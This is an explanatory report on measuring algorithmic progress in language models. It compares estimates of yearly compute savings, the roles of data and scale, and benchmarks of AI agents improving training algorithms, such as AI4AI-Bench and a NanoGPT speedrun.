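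"Algorithmic progress in language models" fitted about 90 variants of its formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of text called Penn Treebank. It chose among the variants by repeatedly leaving out part of the data and checking how well each one predicted it. In the preferred variant, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

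This became the standard figure, but it covers only pretraining, and the data end in 2023. The formula does not separate better data from better use of the same data. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of 22,000-fold, yet the data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving. The paper warns against concluding that modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one.

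### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure of capability, and most other benchmarks can distinguish better models from worse ones for only a year or two. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and its better successor o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older language test.

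Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

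The method can compare two models that share no benchmark. For example, a middling model links an old model to a new one if it shares an easy benchmark with the old model and a hard benchmark with the new one. A program searches for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with three or fewer results. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

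On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a scale with larger numbers and updates it regularly. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering. Models without such training have gained 6 points a year.

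Any single number leaves out differences between models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index, but Fable 5.1 was ahead on the software engineering version. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate because few models do well on them, and Ho, Denain and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates it.

### From the index to a rate of progress

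The fit behind the index uses neither training compute nor release dates. Ho, Denain and colleagues could therefore compare capability with both afterwards, using the formula

C = k × ln F + b

Here F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. They first estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so differences in capability should reflect compute. The average was k = 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that, among the most capable ones, it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

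e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. If extra compute adds little capability, software must account for more of the progress. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Other reasonable choices also change the estimate, even with much the same data. Estimating k from all models with known compute, rather than within families, lowers the rate to about 3. This probably underestimates software progress, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better software, so the fit attributes some of the gains from software to compute. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together gives 20. The least-compute method, applied to narrow ranges of the capability scale, gives rates from 2 to 400,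 with a median of 10.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the index with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a person typically needs for the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated from two model families that the horizon grows roughly as training compute to the power of 0.45. A 3.3-fold yearly increase would therefore require about a 14-fold increase in effective compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, leaving a factor of about 3.5 for better software. Their 95% interval runs from 2 to 37.

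### Retraining old and new methods side by side

An experiment can avoid much of this guesswork. Researchers train one set of models with an old method and another with a new one, at several sizes, using the same data and test. They plot loss against training compute for both and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. They can also add or remove one change at a time to see how much each contributes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used such experiments and reports that measured gains depend strongly on the size of the training run and on the method used as the baseline.

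The main drawback is cost. Few people outside the large companies can afford to repeat even one big training run, so the experiments use small models, and the results may not hold for large ones.

A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun has incidentally produced a similar record. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using the same data and eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record-setting run comes with its code and training curves. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used AI tools to estimate how many operations each of these runs had needed. By 2026, the number had fallen about 30-fold from what 2019 methods required, or 1.6-fold a year.

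Including better data and better choices about how much data to use raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. These added gains are less certain because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2. Gundlach also estimates that better use of hardware cut the cost of training the largest GPT-2 by a further factor of 2.25 between 2019 and 2024. Multiplying the two gains gives almost 700-fold, so hardware use may explain why Cunningham and colleagues' figure for training time is higher.

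Speedrun contestants tune their methods to one small model and one target, and the competition's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Conversely, tests on such a small model would not reveal improvements that help only at larger scale.

### The estimates compared

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
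| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Least compute, with retraining | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | Statistical fit | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical fit | 3× | 1.8–6.3×; with updated data, 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | Statistical fit | 3.5× | 2–37× |
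| Ho, Denain and colleagues | General capability, mostly pretraining | Statistical fit | 6× | 1–50× (Ho later gave 2–50×) |
| Scher | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | Least compute | 16× (median) | 2–200× around a personal estimate of 20× |
| Ho | All training, including post-training | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2–50× |
| Gundlach | Small language models, 2019–2026 | Retraining | 1.6×, or 2.2× with data | None given |

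The ranges are not strictly comparable. Scher's and Ho's are 80% intervals around a personal judgement, while the others are 95% intervals from a statistical calculation that assumes the underlying formula is correct.

Falling prices offer another way to estimate algorithmic progress. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of benchmark performance has dropped 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributes a gain of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this figure next to the 2024 estimate for pretraining and a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three imply that the money or compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is limited evidence,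 however, because the price figure is about running models, not training them. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which lowers the price of its answers but not the compute needed to train it.

Newer publications have not narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window*, an AI governance paper from August 2026, still cites estimates from 3 to 60. A month later, Cunningham and colleagues listed Ho's estimate of 10 as the current one for training as a whole, next to Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5.

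Ho does not put much trust in any particular number, including 10, but thinks the evidence supports progress of "several times per year". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but did far better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. This simple comparison, together with results from other GPT models, implies progress of 2 to 5 times per year. It seems well established that software has improved quickly, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether the yearly factor is closer to 3 or to 20.

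### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement between estimates of algorithmic progress arises because they measure different things. Catch-up progress should be faster than progress at the frontier, and post-training adds gains that studies of pretraining don't measure. The rest of the disagreement comes from poor data and doubtful assumptions.

The most basic problem is that companies often keep their training compute secret. Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimates for models since 2024 uncertain and want companies to publish the real figures. If outsiders estimate that a new model used twice as much compute as it did, they measure only half of its efficiency gain. The least-compute method is especially sensitive to underestimates, because it selects the models with the lowest figures. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200, largely because Epoch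 AI's database had wrong figures for a couple of small models. Other important models are left out because their compute is unknown. Scher had no good estimate for OpenAI's o1, for example, which might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute.

Statistical fits have a different weakness. They usually treat software quality as a function of the date alone, which wrongly implies that all companies have equally good software on any given day. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute and underestimate software progress. It will overestimate progress if the best methods belong to companies with little compute. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that, because of this problem, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers had estimated.

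Distillation further complicates the measurement of algorithmic progress. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, and usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a 30-fold reduction in compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

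Whether to count such savings depends on the question. Scher includes them, reasonably, since a company trying to catch up can use existing models. Counting them is misleading for a self-improvement loop that needs to go beyond the best existing model, because no better teacher is available. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled, but companies do not always disclose distillation. Including the known distilled models changed the main estimate only slightly, from 6 to 5.

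Post-training has become much more important since 2024, but there is little public data on how much compute it uses. Scher counted only pretraining compute, assuming that post-training added less than 10% for most models, though Grok 4 used far more. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute. This was a large one-off gain, and nobody knows how quickly similar ones will follow. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, and none of the estimates of training efficiency subtract this extra compute.

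Finally, companies may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which major AI companies had published results with benchmarks the companies had ignored. Models looked 0.12 units better on the published ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The result is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would not reveal tuning that improves scores on exam-like tests in general without making models more useful.

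### What the measures cannot show

Even a precise yearly rate would not show who or what produced the gain. Two companies could each halve the training compute needed for an ECI score of 150, one by paying people to write better exercises and the other by using an update rule that an AI agent invented. Both would have doubled their algorithmic efficiency, and their gains would look the same on any graph of capability against compute. Measuring the AI's contribution would require internal company records of who proposed, tested and chose each change.

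A sudden acceleration in AI progress would be easier to detect than its cause. Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without an acceleration. In the real data, they found that progress had become almost twice as fast in the spring of 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. The index does not show whether AI systems helped, or whether companies had more compute, better data or new methods.

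The measures also do not show whether one gain makes the next one easier. To find out, researchers would have to compare the growth in efficiency with the growth in research effort, and know that the measured capability matters for AI research. Ho, Denain and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which make up only part of AI research.

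## What the measured gains consist of: new algorithms, better data or larger scale

Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that software progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability about tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the compute needed should have fallen by a factor of about a million between them. Yet their designs are broadly similar, and both are Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. DeepSeek-V3 uses a different form of attention and a different way of marking each token's position. It is also a "mixture of experts", which means that only some of its weights are used to process each token. Ho found it hard to see how such changes could add up to a factor of a million.

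Ho's two possible explanations are that much of the gain comes from better data, or that a few changes to the algorithm save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If either is correct, researchers have discovered fewer powerful learning algorithms than the yearly rates suggest.

### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people wrongly credit algorithms with every gain that compute does not explain. Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages, while newer ones learn from text that developers have selected, or generated with other models, to teach skills that they want and that benchmarks measure.

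Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The architecture and training setup are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs vastly better, which Millidge attributes to its training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, a few of which contained mathematics or code, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that prepared it for the tests. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't include them.

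The comparison is not entirely fair, because Qwen3's developers also used more data, and therefore more compute for a model of the same size. Microsoft's Phi models, which Millidge also mentions, are better evidence. Microsoft trained them largely on synthetic text, and they performed unusually well for their size and training compute.

Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025. Some of this money pays doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and some pays for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings, such as close copies of the Amazon and Airbnb websites, where a model can practise tasks. The spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute the data save.

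Ho finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and distillation, which can cut a small model's training compute thirtyfold if the teacher model's compute isn't counted. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Ho and colleagues had earlier split their own estimate into better use of data and better use of weights. Most of the gain seemed to come from better use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that result.

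Millidge admitted to having little detailed evidence and proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, comes close to this experiment. It combines seven public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same period. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest text collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

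The models were trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations and then evaluated on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest recipe and the newest data reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the two savings would give.

This supports Millidge, but only at a tiny scale. Training Qwen3-8B took about 170,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Data quality matters a great deal for a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb mediocre text along with the good. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of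 Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), reports that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

The experiment also left out synthetic text, examples by human experts and reinforcement learning, which are central to Millidge's account of recent models. The gain from data at the frontier could therefore be smaller or larger than 12-fold. The 3.7-fold figure probably understates the gains from the newer recipes, because many of their changes make large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down but save nothing in small runs.

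If data drive most of the progress, recursive self-improvement may not need many new learning algorithms. AI agents could write exercises, build environments and test each batch by training a small model on it. In response to the experiment, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find by trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give a one-time boost, but they think that the supply of post-training data could keep growing and that AI systems could help produce it. Ho considers it possible that better reinforcement-learning environments alone could lead to a software intelligence explosion.

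Millidge drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If experts have to supply examples for each skill, then the models still lack some essential ability to learn. Adding skills this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and would be unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. Who is right depends largely on whether AI systems can take over the experts' work and on how much practice at one task improves performance at others.

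### Larger training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, provides the main evidence for the explanation based on scale. It compares Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary, whereas a Transformer uses attention.

The researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes on the same collection of web text. The models were very small (the Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights), and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. To reach the same loss, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

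The saving grows because the two scaling laws have different exponents. With a floor of 1.9, the fitted curves are

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

where L is the loss and C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C to the power of 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. The saving therefore grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

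Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2 × 10²³ operations, which they took as the size of a leading training run in 2025, and added estimates for other changes.

| Change | Saving at 2 × 10²³ operations |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 846-fold |
| Better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data | Nearly 10-fold |
| Mixture of experts and the other changes they considered | About 2.5-fold |
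| All changes together | 21,400-fold |

The first two changes make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on scale. The second is the switch away from the 2020 advice of Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the model and its data should grow at the same rate. Following the older advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more as the runs grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch as the correction of a single mistake, so it hardly counts as a new learning algorithm.

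Most of the other changes had modest effects. A newer activation function, a simple formula inside each layer of the network, reduced the compute needed 1.17-fold. The choice of schedule for the learning rate, which sets how strongly each correction changes the weights, made less than 5% difference. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes at once, they found a combined saving of 1.3-fold, compared with the 3.4-fold they got by multiplying the separate savings. They compare this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T. Combining the benefits researchers report for individual methods can therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

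Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If companies train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time, its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues assume always needs twice as much compute for the same performance.

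### How far the scale explanation goes

The 21,400-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. According to Ho, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves extend more than a millionfold beyond them, and a small error in an exponent can greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues first estimated the total saving by 2023 at 6,930-fold and later revised it to 3,360-fold. If the difference between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the revised figure could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. People have also spent far more time learning to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

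The advantage of Transformers roughly quadrupled within the range of the experiments, so the conclusion that it grows with scale is safer than any figure for 10²³ operations. Other changes may also depend on scale more than the table suggests. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one of which found 7-fold compute savings at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold savings at 10²⁰, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold saving. The studies disagree about the size of the effect, but in both it grows with compute.

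Gundlach and colleagues' earlier total is about a third of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Better data could still explain some of the progress that these figures miss, because both are based on the loss on general text, and a model can get much better at mathematics or programming exercises without getting much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

Neither really solves Ho's puzzle. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest saving in the table does not help explain the million-fold gain since then. The other changes give about 25-fold, or 250-fold with the highest estimate for mixture of experts. Multiplying the higher figure by the 12-fold gain from data gives 3,000, which is more than 300 times too small. Post-training and synthetic data may account for some of the rest, but the rate of tenfold a year may also be too high for this period.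 At threefold a year, the total gain would be only about 730-fold, which these sources could explain.

### Why better algorithms might stall on fixed compute

Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show how scale dependence could stop a loop. Researchers usually assume that

C = A × T

where C is now an index of AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Under this assumption, doubling A always doubles C. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

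C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them.

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 1,600 |

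Suppose a company has 10 units of compute and its AI researchers raise the quality of its algorithms from 5 to 1,000. In the usual model, capability rises 200-fold. In the alternative model, capability can't exceed the square of compute (T²), so it only doubles, from 50 to 100. If the company then doubles its compute, capability in this model quadruples to 400 with no further improvement in the algorithms.

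The last three rows also show how measurements can mislead. An outsider who assumes the usual model would calculate the quality of the algorithms as C / T, which gives 10, 20 and 40. The algorithms would seem to be improving as fast as compute, although A stays at 1,000. Using that trend to predict what AI researchers could achieve on fixed compute would be a serious mistake.

Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit. Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate what would have happened from 2017 to 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The same changes would have made training 155 times more efficient instead of 21,400 times, so efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. However, nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can't count on another change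 of that size.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but expects its effect to be small. The distortion depends on how much compute grows between the two models being compared. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the algorithmic gain appears to be 3.3-fold.

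To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms but only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across many orders of magnitude.

Davidson is guessing that companies measure their progress over such short periods, and wants them to publish the data needed to check. The correction could also be too small if larger training runs help researchers discover new methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume a strong version of this idea in their forecasts, that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out an explosion based on software alone, so their model provides no evidence against one.

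### Would researchers find other methods if compute stopped growing?

Cunningham and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that past algorithms depended on scale because researchers were looking for methods that worked at scale. Companies that expect ever larger training runs have good reason to develop methods that suit them, but little reason to look for methods that would need more compute than they will ever have, which they could not test anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers might concentrate on getting more from small training runs, as many academic laboratories already do. AI systems with a fixed stock of chips could do the same. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of innovation responds to incentives.

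The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence that training can become more efficient without larger scale, since the compute needed to train its small model kept falling even though the model didn't grow. But progress was slower than most estimates for frontier models, possibly because far less money and effort went into the speedrun.

Ho suspects that large gains on fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise people would already have found them. Companies had some incentive to look, since a method that halves the cost of training at every scale would save them a lot of money even while their training runs are growing. But the search so far has relied on human researchers, and Ho does not rule out that a large number of very capable AI researchers would find such gains.

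Forethought adds that each increase in compute may make new methods useful. If compute stopped growing after a large expansion, researchers might still have many such methods to discover. Scale dependence would then lower the estimate of past progress on fixed compute, but also weaken the reason to expect the same rate in future.

### Which explanation fits 2025 and 2026?

A scale-dependent improvement produces growing savings only if training runs grow. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was probably a stronger explanation than scale.

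More recent statements from Anthropic also count against larger scale as the source of the gains. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling and is now the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement and said that models could now achieve more with the same compute or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). These statements are stronger evidence against scale than they are evidence that algorithms mattered more than data, because "algorithmic progress" often includes better data.

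Reinforcement learning makes that second distinction especially difficult. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, reports that progress on Epoch's capabilities index accelerated in spring 2024, and that progress on METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% that October. It notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Training a model on tasks with checkable answers requires a suitable method, a large supply of tasks, and a model that already succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. Millidge considers the method the main truly algorithmic advance of recent years, but says it depends heavily on data. Forethought thinks it probably works better at larger scale, since small models level off much earlier, but nobody has measured this effect of scale as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for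 Transformers.

Pretraining loss can't show how much each source contributed because, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning. Public evidence suggests that progress in 2025 and 2026 came more from better data than from larger training runs, although much of that data became useful only because developers had learned how to make reinforcement learning work. New algorithms may also have begun to contribute more. In 2025, Millidge saw large companies adopting bigger changes to the architecture than before, and a new optimizer, Muon, starting to replace the standard one. A company could measure the contributions directly by training a model with last year's recipe on this year's data and environments, using the same compute, and then publish the result.

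## How well AI systems improve learning algorithms today

People devised almost all of the learning algorithms behind the measured gains, from the Transformer to the optimizer Muon. There are a few exceptions. Chi and colleagues recount that a program called AutoML-Zero evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and that another search program found the optimizer Lion. Researchers built these programs only to search for algorithms. An AI agent based on a language model is more flexible because it can read a whole research project's code, form a theory about why training goes badly, rewrite any part of the code and test the result.

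### Ten training algorithms to improve

AI4AI-Bench, the benchmark by Chi and colleagues, contains ten research repositories, each with code that researchers have used to train or modify a model with a different kind of method. One trains a language model on worked examples to write programs, another trains a model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning, and a third shrinks a trained language model by removing some of its weights. The agent has to improve the method in each repository.

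1. The agent gets four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip. It can change any of the training code and check its ideas as often as it likes with a quick, approximate test.
2. After four hours the agent stops. It hands over its code, but no trained weights and no notes.
3. The code runs from a clean start for up to twelve hours.
4. An evaluator that the agent could never query scores up to three saved versions of the resulting model and counts the best one.

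The original code also goes through the last two steps, with the same chip and time limit, so a submission can win only through its changes to the code.

The repositories measure success in different units, so the benchmark converts every result to a scale from 0 to 1. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the original code scores 0.1, and the best conceivable result scores 1. Above 0.1, the formula is

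score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original result to the optimum)

For example, one submission raised the share of solved Sokoban puzzles from 17% to 55%, which is 46% of the possible improvement, and scored 0.51.

Chi and colleagues tested six systems, each combining a model and a scaffold, at up to six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The systems made 290 attempts, with a mean score of 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, roughly a sixth of the way from the original code to the optimum. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, so the agent either made the method worse or delivered nothing that worked.

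These scores look lower than they should because some of the optimal results are impossible to reach. In the task of shrinking a language model, for example, a score of 1 would require the model to predict every token of a set of Wikipedia articles with certainty. No human expert attempted the tasks, so the results can't be used to compare agents with people. Still, they show that a strong agent given four hours often fails to beat existing code.

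Success also varied widely by task. In the shrinking task, 27 of the 29 configurations (each a system at one reasoning setting) beat the original. In the task of training a model on worked programming examples, only two clearly did, and the better one raised the share of solved problems from 12.7% to 13.8%. Perfect scores on Sokoban account for much of Opus 5's lead, and without that task its average drops to about 0.20.

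### Tuning a training run or changing how the model learns

An agent can raise its score by designing a better algorithm or by only adjusting the old one. To distinguish the two, Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the changes in the submissions into eight kinds. Four affect how training is run: its length, its settings (such as the learning rate), which saved version is kept, and how many weights training may adjust. The other four affect how the model learns: changes to the loss, the update rule, the source of supervision, and the training data.

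Of the 263 submissions with changes that fitted these categories, 122 changed the learning procedure in some way, including through new data or supervision. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that did not change how the model learns. Almost all submissions changed how long training lasted or how often it saved the model, and a third changed the loss.

These results don't show that agents would do better if they changed the learning procedure more often, because the agents chose for themselves what to change. Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems made such changes more often, and those systems would probably have scored higher anyway. An agent may also have rewritten a loss mainly where its quick tests had already shown that the new one worked. Leaving out Sokoban reduces the difference from 0.100 to 0.054. The pattern does hold within four of the five models,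 so differences in strength between models don't fully explain it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign agents either to change the learning procedure or to leave it alone.

The evidence on reasoning effort is better, because the researchers set it themselves. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning gives agents the "nerve" to attempt harder changes. They may be right, but agents also tested and edited more. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the only one with the lowest setting, the typical agent's tests in four hours rose from 4 to 16, and its edited lines of code from 18 to 246. Failures also became rarer, with 12 of the 19 zero scores coming from the two lowest settings. More reasoning did not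 always help. Opus 5 had its best average score, 0.288, at medium effort and averaged 0.225 at the maximum.

One of the successful submissions came from the shrinking task. The original method ranks the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older language model from Meta, and removes the least useful ones in one pass, with no further training. This leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4, meaning it is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 53 equally likely ones. An agent replaced this with a three-stage method. The new method picks the weights to remove by a different rule and adjusts the remaining ones, then trains each layer of the smaller model to imitate the same layer of the original, and finally trains the whole model to imitate the original's predictions.

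The agent's first version had a perplexity of 572, far worse than the original. The agent traced the problem to a bug that overwrote the input to the first layer, so the pruning step used data from a much later layer. Fixing the bug reduced perplexity to just over 13. This is competent research engineering, and it changed how the model learns. But such distillation is a standard technique, and the original method involved no training, so part of the gain came from using more computation.

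### Speedruns

Agents can do more when they have days instead of hours. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss. This version counts training steps rather than seconds. Faster code can't reduce the number of steps, so an agent has to make the model learn more from each one. This version is therefore an unusually clean test of algorithmic improvement in the strict sense.

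Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access. It started from a well-tuned method that needed 3,290 steps, and was told only that a better method existed. The best human entry needed 2,600 steps. A claimed record had to be confirmed by the average of eight training runs, to guard against luck.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
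| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, while the best human entry cut it by 21%. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap by the end of the first day and needed more than another week for the rest.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas that resemble published methods, such as limiting the size of each update or averaging the weights near the end of training. The models differed mainly in how well they experimented. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single unlucky run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried discarded ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 also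 tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

Prime Intellect thinks methods from such a competition may not work in large training runs. Published research in the models' training data may also have helped the agents, even without internet access. Still, the agents can clearly improve a learning algorithm when they start behind the human record and have a precise number to optimize.

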